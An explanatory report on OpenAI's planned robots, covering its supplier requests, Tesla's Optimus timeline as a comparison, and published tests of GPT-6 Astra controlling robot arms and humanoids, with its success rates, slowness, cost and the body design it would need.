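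The request gives no budget. Manufacturers had until June 2026 to send initial proposals, and OpenAI planned to select suppliers in March 2027 and begin joint planning in April. It expected to start some partnerships earlier, but a supplier chosen on the normal schedule would have little time to deliver parts for the robot demonstration that Altman expects in 2027. The demonstration robot will therefore probably depend on small batches of parts, either made in OpenAI's own workshop or bought.

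OpenAI requested proposals without placing an order, and wrote that taking part did not commit it to pay for them. Its wider aim was to move much of its hardware manufacturing to the United States over ten years, and it accepted applications only for sites there. An American magnet factory could still depend on materials from Chinese processors, so a domestic supplier would reduce the risk of a shortage but might not remove it.

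### How long Tesla has needed for Optimus

Tesla began producing its humanoid robot, Optimus, about five years after announcing it, according to humanoid.guide's summary of Forbes reporting. The company missed its 2025 target of about 10,000 robots, and by early September 2026 it had not shipped any to customers. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has called Optimus the company's hardest product to scale, because many of its components and much of its supply chain are new.

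If OpenAI needed the same five years from Altman's confirmation of the humanoid in August 2026, production would start in 2031. It would start in about 2030 if the five years began with OpenAI's first new hardware advertisements, which had appeared by early 2025. Either date is compatible with a demonstration in 2027.

Tesla's history is only a rough guide, however. Tesla already designed motors and batteries for its cars and had factories to make them, while OpenAI has no comparable manufacturing base. But OpenAI can hire engineers who have worked on earlier humanoids and buy from suppliers that have since learned to make the parts. Other manufacturers are already delivering robots, and Koetsier reports that global humanoid shipments rose 272% in the first half of 2026, so not every company has had Tesla's difficulties. A simpler machine for data centers could also reach production sooner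 than a humanoid, because it might need fewer actuators and no legs.

OpenAI's job advertisements do not support a much faster schedule for the humanoid. OpenAI was still looking for people to lead actuator design and control software, which a company about to start production in late 2026 would normally have settled.

### What a product division could add

OpenAI wanted engineers on its robots who had experience turning a working prototype into something a factory can make repeatedly. Makers of consumer devices usually do this in three rounds of trial builds. Engineering validation checks that the design works, design validation checks that it still works with the intended materials and manufacturing methods, and production validation checks that the factory can make it at the required speed and quality. OpenAI considered knowledge of these rounds an advantage for its actuator designer,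 and it was willing to hire electrical engineers who had worked on wearables, cameras and other consumer electronics.

The supply chains for OpenAI's robots and consumer devices already overlapped. In January 2026 one team received the proposals for devices, robots and data centers, and the company wanted encoders and electromechanical modules for both robots and consumer devices. Buyers working on both could inspect a supplier once and use it for either. They could also warn the robot engineers early if a part was too expensive or would take six months to arrive.

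These benefits depend on whether Tang Tan's device group, which has the manufacturing experience, is part of the Applied organization. If it is not, the robot engineers have joined colleagues who mostly know how to release software. Those colleagues could help with the customer accounts, remote updates and support that a robot will eventually need, but they could do little about hardware problems such as an overheating motor.

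Device engineers would also have a lot to learn about robots. Unlike a home speaker with a few moving parts, a robot has to carry 5 kg boxes past people, and its gears have to absorb the shock of a fall. The robot engineers would still need their own dynamometers, safety analysis and specialists in high-torque motors. Device experience would help most with circuit boards, cameras, outer shells and assembly, and least with the actuators, which cost the most.

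Sharing suppliers with the device group could slow robot development. A consumer device may need parts by the million, while an early robot program may need a few hundred motors before its design changes. If the same small purchasing team handles both, it is likely to put the device first, especially in the months before launch.

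## Whether a general-purpose model can run a robot, and what body it would need

GPT-6 Astra can operate a robot without any robot training, and on some simulated tests it beats models built to control robots. But it is slow, and poor at tasks that depend on touch. A robot that relied on it would need fast controllers, well-placed sensors and a safe way to wait for the next command.

OpenAI says it reorganized because of Astra's success with robots, but the published measurements come from outside researchers, most of whom tested the model within two months of its release on 3 September 2026.

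### From camera images to movements

In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026) connected Astra to robot arms through a small program that gives the model five tools. Astra starts by requesting an observation, which contains color images from the robot's cameras and the measured positions of its joints and grippers. It can also load a recorded example of the task. It then writes a movement command as numbers that specify how many meters to move each gripper, how far to rotate it and how wide to open its fingers.

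Conventional control software carries out the command in small steps. It checks each step against the joint limits, and on a two-armed robot it rejects the step for both arms if either arm's command is invalid. Astra receives new images and a measurement of how far the gripper ended up from its target. It can then choose the next command, look back at an earlier image or check whether the task is complete.

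Suppose Astra commands the gripper to move 6 cm down toward a cup, and the control software reports that the gripper stopped 2 cm short. The new image may show the fingers resting on the rim, in which case Astra can raise the gripper, shift it sideways and try again. The control software could not have identified the rim as the obstacle, because it tracks only joints and positions. It also does not guarantee that the arm will avoid other objects or that a grasp will hold.

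How well a general-purpose model controls a robot depends partly on the form of its commands. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), by the Joint Research Team, compares several forms on RoboDojo, a set of simulated tasks for two-armed robots. Astra's average success rate was 15.6% when it gave a target position for the gripper and 9.7% when it set the joint angles. An image shows where a cup is, but not the elbow angle needed to reach it. The success rate rose to 20% when Astra could send between one and four movements at a time, and Astra used less than half as many tokens, the small units of text and image data that a model processes.

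Astra can also write a program that moves the robot. Nvidia's ASPIRE software has a model write control code and run it. If the robot fails, the model searches the recorded images, grasp points and collisions for the cause, corrects the code and saves what worked. According to 凤凰网's *英伟达开源机器人Harness！接入GPT-6 Astra一夜刷爆所有基准* (2026), Nvidia switched ASPIRE to Astra on the day of its release, and the success rate on 80 simulated tasks from the LIBERO-Pro test reached 99% overnight. The robot can rerun a saved program without waiting for the model to process each movement, so this approach may avoid much of the delay, at least when objects are roughly in the positions the program was written for.

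Some tests pair Astra with a model trained on robot data. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026), a paper from the Chinese robot maker Galbot, calls this hybrid control. Under direct control, Astra sends commands straight to conventional control software. In one hybrid set-up, the vision-language-action model π0.5 proposed 50 steps of movement at a time, and Astra either let the robot carry out the first 1 to 15 or substituted a correction of 1 to 5 steps. The robot followed π0.5 for 85.6% of its steps, so a "robot run by Astra" may be following a specialized model most of the time.

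### Where Astra beats specialized models

In Astranomy, a study published on 14 October, Nvidia researchers tested Astra on RoboLab-120, a set of 120 simulated tasks, without training it on robot data. Astra scored 74.8%, against 51% for Lakeside, the best specialized policy. According to 宋, the best set-up ran Astra inside Codex, which kept the earlier steps of the attempt available. Astra scored 66.3% when it produced actions directly, so the software around the model added 8.5 percentage points.

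Astra also did about as well on RoboLab with vague instructions as with the standard wording, according to 虎嗅网's *2027年，不让通用模型控制机器人，不算前沿AI* (2026). That would help on a work site, where people rarely use a test's standard wording.

The Joint Research Team measured lower RoboLab scores for Astra, 57.1% with the standard step limit and 69.2% with ten times as many steps. The best specialized policy in its comparison scored 42.9%. This differs from the specialized score in Nvidia's study, apparently because the two studies chose different entries from the test's public leaderboard, which changes as developers submit new policies. The Joint Research Team's list probably did not include Lakeside. Astra's lead varied less between the studies than the scores did. With direct output, it was 15.3 points in Nvidia's study and 14.2 points in the Joint Research Team's with the standard step limit.

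RoboLab suits a general-purpose model, however. It provides no training data for its tasks, so specialized policies have to rely on what they learned elsewhere. The Galbot team selected ten of its tasks, most of which involved one arm picking up objects and putting them in the right place, and Astra succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts. Astra did much worse on its own in tests with harder movements or more stages.

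| Simulated test | Attempts per method | Astra alone | Astra with π0.5 | π0.5 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboLab, 10 tasks | 50 | 98% | 92% | 36% |
| RoboDojo, 10 tasks | 50 | 26% | 48% | 16% |
| RoboCasa365, 15 tasks | 75 | 33% | 39% | 23% |

The RoboDojo comparison favors Astra a little, because the Galbot team deliberately chose mostly tasks on which π0.5 had done badly. The team also took π0.5's figure from published results and adjusted it to match the selected tasks.

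RoboCasa365 tests a mobile robot with an arm in simulated kitchens. The small gap in average success between Astra alone and Astra with π0.5 could easily be due to chance, but the gap was larger on combinations of actions that π0.5 had not seen in training. On those, Astra alone succeeded in 56% of attempts, Astra with π0.5 in 36%, and π0.5 alone in 4%. Adding a trained policy seems to raise the success rate on familiar tasks but lower it on unfamiliar ones.

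Astra also navigated well. In simulated buildings, with one forward camera and no map, it reached the goal in 92% of 50 attempts on one set of route instructions. When it had to find a type of object without a route, it succeeded in 82% of attempts on one set of buildings and 56% on another, often after long detours.

Examples and extra time can greatly raise the scores. The Joint Research Team let Astra study recorded demonstrations and write notes and helper programs for each task. With these and ten times the usual number of steps, it succeeded in 81.9% of attempts on RoboDojo, roughly three times its rate within the normal step limit. Much of the gain came from noticing mistakes and trying again. But the attempts took more than three hours each on average, and they ran in simulation, where the robot could not wear out.

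### Tasks that depend on touch

Astra fails mostly at tasks that require the robot to control force or change its grip. In *LLM4Robot-Bench*, Yu, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested Astra on 16 household tasks, both on a real robot and in a matching simulation. Astra had three attempts at each task in each setting, with no examples to learn from.

| What the task requires | Examples | Real robot | Simulation |
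|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a grip and lining objects up | Hanging a hat, nesting cups | 12 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Controlling force without changing grip | Opening and closing a drawer, wiping a whiteboard | 10 of 21 | 10 of 21 |
| Changing grip while controlling force | Unscrewing a bottle cap, sweeping up scattered blocks | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Astra often made some progress before it failed. For example, it could turn a bottle cap partway, but the gripper could not turn the cap far enough in one go, so the robot had to let go, grip it again and keep turning without undoing the earlier turn. The twelve failures show that Astra is far from reliable at such tasks. They do not prove that the tasks are impossible for it, since a robot that succeeded one time in five would still fail all twelve attempts about 7% of the time.

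The match between real and simulated results matters for judging the other tests. O'Shei warns that simulation scores often do not carry over to real deployments. In this study, ten of the 16 tasks had the same number of successes in both settings, and the other six differed by one. A carefully matched simulation can therefore show roughly which physical tasks Astra can do, though it leaves out the effects of waiting.

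Other tests on real robots found the same pattern. The Joint Research Team connected Astra to eight robots, from single arms to a humanoid. Astra moved rigid objects in 17 of 18 attempts and folded cloth in two of four attempts on one of the arms. It failed all 11 attempts to insert a plug, across three robots. Zhou and colleagues measured an overall success rate of 40% on a real robot. Simple pick-and-place tasks worked reliably, but some tasks that needed precise movement failed every time.

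In simulation, Astra succeeded in 76% of attempts on RoboTwin 2.0 and 26.9% on RoboDojo. Across five established tests, including these two and RoboCasa GR1, it showed good understanding of tasks but weaker precision and coordination. Its success rate fell to 11.1% on tasks designed to be easy to understand but to require exact angles and combined turning and sliding. So Astra often identifies where an object should go but fails to work out a movement that gets it there.

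The hardest test for a robot hand is to move an object it is already holding, as OpenAI's Dactyl did with a block in 2018. The Galbot team had Astra rotate a cylinder in a simulated hand from five starting positions. Astra kept the cylinder within the target angle for 0.51% of the steps, compared with 76.9% for a policy trained by reinforcement learning. With a rectangular block, the rates were 4.4% and 63.5%. Astra never dropped the block but turned it too slowly, because it kept gripping with fingers that needed to let go and move.

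A general-purpose model can probably choose what a humanoid's hands should do, but for now a trained policy would have to control the hands for much of it.

### How long the model takes to decide

The Galbot team also had Astra plan the whole-body movement of a simulated humanoid that had to walk through an obstacle course. For each half second of movement, Astra wrote 1,625 numbers, in 25 rows of 65, describing the body's speed and tilt and the position and speed of 29 joints. A separate trained controller tried to follow these numbers.

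The final attempt covered 30 seconds of walking and used 250 calls to the model. Each call therefore accounted for an average of 0.12 seconds of walking, so the robot usually received a new plan long before it had finished the last half second. The calls took an average of 39.86 seconds each:

250 × 39.86 = 9,965 seconds, or about 2 hours and 46 minutes.

9,965 ÷ 30 ≈ 332.

Astra took about 332 times as long to plan the walk as the robot took to carry it out. The researchers could run the experiment only by pausing the simulation during every call. A real humanoid would have fallen over during the first call. Even with the pauses, none of Astra's five attempts reached the goal, and the last ended 6.5 meters short of it. A specialized planner took about 0.08 seconds per plan and got the robot there in 13.18 seconds.

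If the robot had carried out each half-second plan in full, it would have needed only 60 calls, and Astra would have been about 80 times too slow instead of 332. But the robot would have corrected its course less often, which would probably have made it less stable.

Walking is an extreme case because Astra had to write so many numbers. A robot arm on a table needs fewer, but it still waits a long time for each decision. In one test, each decision took 18.56 seconds, and putting a pen in a holder took four hours and cost $55, according to 虎嗅网's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026). The same article gives 37 seconds as the time available to load each part on a BMW production line, which works out to 389 parts in four hours.

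Even the slower of the two models in Figure's Helix would produce at least about 130 updates in the time Astra took to make one decision about the pen.

A faster model could remove most of the delay, but not all of it. On the Joint Research Team's real humanoid, a Unitree G1, Astra's deliberation took up about 90% of each run, and a single attempt to handle an object took more than an hour. Even if the model answered instantly, the movement in an hour-long attempt would still take about six minutes. That might be acceptable for an occasional job, but few customers would pay for a robot that slow on a production line.

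Astra's delays are also expensive. Across 50 RoboDojo attempts, direct control used 1.13 billion tokens and hybrid control used 625 million. Most were repeats of earlier input, which are billed at a lower rate, and the Joint Research Team estimates that such a mix costs about $1 per million tokens. At that price, each successful attempt cost about $87 with Astra alone and $26 when Astra worked with π0.5, a specialized policy that also raised the success rate.

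### What the robot's body would need

A robot that depends on a slow model has to stay safe and stable by itself for perhaps half a minute at a time.

Most obviously, the robot would need a fast low-level controller on board. In some of the Galbot team's humanoid simulations, trained controllers coordinated the body 50 times a second, while the joints received corrections 500 times a second. At those rates, a delay of 39.86 seconds would span about 2,000 adjustments of the body and 20,000 of each joint.

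Good controllers made Astra much more useful on a humanoid. When it only had to choose things such as walking speed, direction and hand position, it succeeded in 50 of 60 attempts at one set of simulated humanoid tasks. On the real G1, Astra used the manufacturer's walking controls to turn, approach a target and stop in all three attempts. OpenAI's humanoid will therefore need good walking and balancing software even if Astra makes all the high-level decisions.

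The robot also needs a computer of its own. A model of Astra's class would be hard to fit into a robot, but smaller policies may fit. NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs* describes robot policies based on models with 16 billion and 4 billion parameters. If each parameter takes two bytes, the larger model needs 32 gigabytes of memory and the smaller one 8, not counting working memory. In August 2026 NVIDIA published instructions for adapting the smaller model to run on a robot's onboard computer. So one plausible design has Astra in a data center, a small policy on the robot and a simple controller for the joints.

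Waiting also drains the battery. Suppose a humanoid uses 200 watts to stand still with its computer running. If it spends 54 minutes of an hour-long job waiting for decisions, the waiting uses 180 watt-hours, or 18% of a 1-kilowatt-hour battery. A wheeled robot with brakes on its joints could switch off most of its motors while it waited, but a two-legged robot has to keep balancing unless it can sit or lean against something.

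The motors can also overheat, because a motor holding up an arm needs current even when the arm is still. Under slow control, a motor may have to hold a load for an hour to do a job that takes a person a minute. The Joint Research Team had to end both attempts at collecting flowers with one wheeled robot when its torso overheated. On another robot, the finger joints stalled under load during repeated grasps, and one hand reached 62 °C. Brakes and better cooling would help, but both add weight.

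The robot also needs a safe way to stop. Engineers often program machines to stop when they receive no command for a short time. With Astra, a long silence might mean that the connection has failed or that the model is still processing, so the robot would need a separate signal, sent many times a second, to show that the connection works. Each command should also end in a position where the robot can safely wait, because a wheeled robot that kept moving at 1 meter per second would travel about 40 meters during one 39.86-second call.

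Some robots can stop more easily than others. An arm on a table can lock its joints, and a wheeled base can brake. A humanoid that cuts power to its legs falls and could land on someone, so it needs enough battery power and onboard software to lower itself or keep standing after it loses contact with the data center. In the Joint Research Team's tests, a person held an emergency stop throughout, which would be expensive for a commercial robot.

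The model also has to see what the robot is doing. The team tested a single arm on putting a flower in a vase. Its wrist camera pointed down at the stem and did not show the mouth of the vase, and the flower ended up on the table. On a two-armed robot, Astra moved the free arm until its wrist camera had a clear view, then completed the task. This one comparison suggests that a camera on each wrist is a cheap improvement, though it proves little about two-armed robots in general. *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test*, a November study, gave Astra a head camera as well as two wrist cameras.

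Cameras cannot show how hard a hand is squeezing, so the model has to receive information about force, motor load and temperature in some other form. Astra had no direct measure of the load its commands put on the overheated hand. Zhou and colleagues found that Astra could use touch-sensor readings to correct its movements, which gives OpenAI a reason to continue the touch-sensor work it was hiring for. Those sensors would be most useful if a fast policy on the robot could also use their readings, since a slice of bread can fold long before Astra replies.

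Astra may also work faster with a precise description of the robot. *Robot Manipulation with GPT-6-Astra* (2026) compared a description in words with files that gave the shape of each part, the arrangement of the joints and the positions of the cameras. It links some of the time saved to Astra using this geometry in its calculations. A company that designs its own robot already has such files, and OpenAI's hardware engineers could supply them with every new version of the robot.

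These requirements favor a wheeled base with two arms, brakes and several cameras as Astra's first body. Such a robot can stand still for a minute without falling, and a camera on one arm can show the model what the other is doing. Legs would be useful on stairs or rough ground, but Astra is currently too slow to balance on them.

### Jobs that can wait

Astra is best suited to jobs in which nothing important changes before it responds. A robot could sort rigid parts overnight, put tools back in their places or carry a box to a technician. Taking ten minutes to recognize the right box would be acceptable because the box would still be there. But the robot would need fast software to avoid people on the way.

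Astra navigated well in simulation, but on one of the Joint Research Team's real wheeled robots it completed only 9 of 23 navigation and search attempts. A robot that failed this often would need a map, and probably a conventional navigation program to use it.

Altman appears to have data centers in mind for OpenAI's first robots, where the floors are flat and the equipment mostly stays in place. A wheeled robot could bring a replacement part to the right rack, but plugging it in would be harder, given Astra's 11 failures with plugs. Nvidia's specialized models usually succeed at this, so a hybrid robot might be able to do both. Until then, a robot that fetches the part and leaves the connection to a technician would fit Altman's description of robots that support skilled workers.

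Cooking is a poor fit for a robot run by a general-purpose model. The Joint Research Team tested Astra in a simulated apartment where time kept passing while the model thought. Astra correctly decided to turn off the burner once an egg had set, but the burner stayed on for about another 90 seconds and the egg charred. In another run, the robot opened the refrigerator to put away milk, then started carrying fruit and left the door open for nearly eight minutes. A faster model might have saved the egg, but the refrigerator stayed open because Astra failed to keep track of the room.

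A personal robot would run into such problems every day. In a home, children and pets move around, pans get hotter and taps keep running while the robot makes a decision. The humanoid that Altman wants everyone to own would need either to decide much faster than the machines OpenAI plans to start with, or to have a capable policy on board that could act without waiting for Astra.

### Newer and smaller models

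Most of these measurements are from September and October 2026, and models are improving quickly. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, but *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (2026) still used the original GPT-6 Astra in November. The older scores may understate what OpenAI's current model can do with a robot, especially one that OpenAI's own engineers have set up.

Other companies' models are already competitive. Jim Fan, Nvidia's head of robotics, said in October that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was slightly better than Astra in his team's system and that Sonnet 5.5 offered better value, according to 虎嗅网. If several general-purpose models can control a robot about equally well, OpenAI will find it harder to stand out by supplying only the model, which would be an argument for building its own hardware.

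Small robot models can respond much faster than Astra, but they lack some of its breadth. On the RoboLab tasks that Astra completed in 98% of attempts, a policy based on Cosmos 3 Nano, one of Nvidia's smaller models, succeeded in 36%. Developers may be able to narrow that gap by distilling Astra's strengths into a small model.

Better software can also get more from the existing model. When the Joint Research Team had Astra review four of π0.5's proposed movements at a time instead of one, token use fell by 63.5% and the success rate rose slightly, from 23.6% to 25.8%. Such savings would make a slow job cheaper, but they are small compared with the factor of 332 in the walking test. OpenAI would have to double the model's speed more than eight times to close that gap by speed alone.

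Wang Xingxing of Unitree is more optimistic. He thinks robots may be able to tidy a room on instruction by the end of 2026 or in 2027, and he has predicted that GPT-7 could largely solve robot control, according to 虎嗅网. Most participants at IROS 2026, a robotics conference, instead expected general-purpose and specialized models to divide the work. OpenAI could build the same wheeled robot either way, but it would need far less of its own control software if Wang is right.
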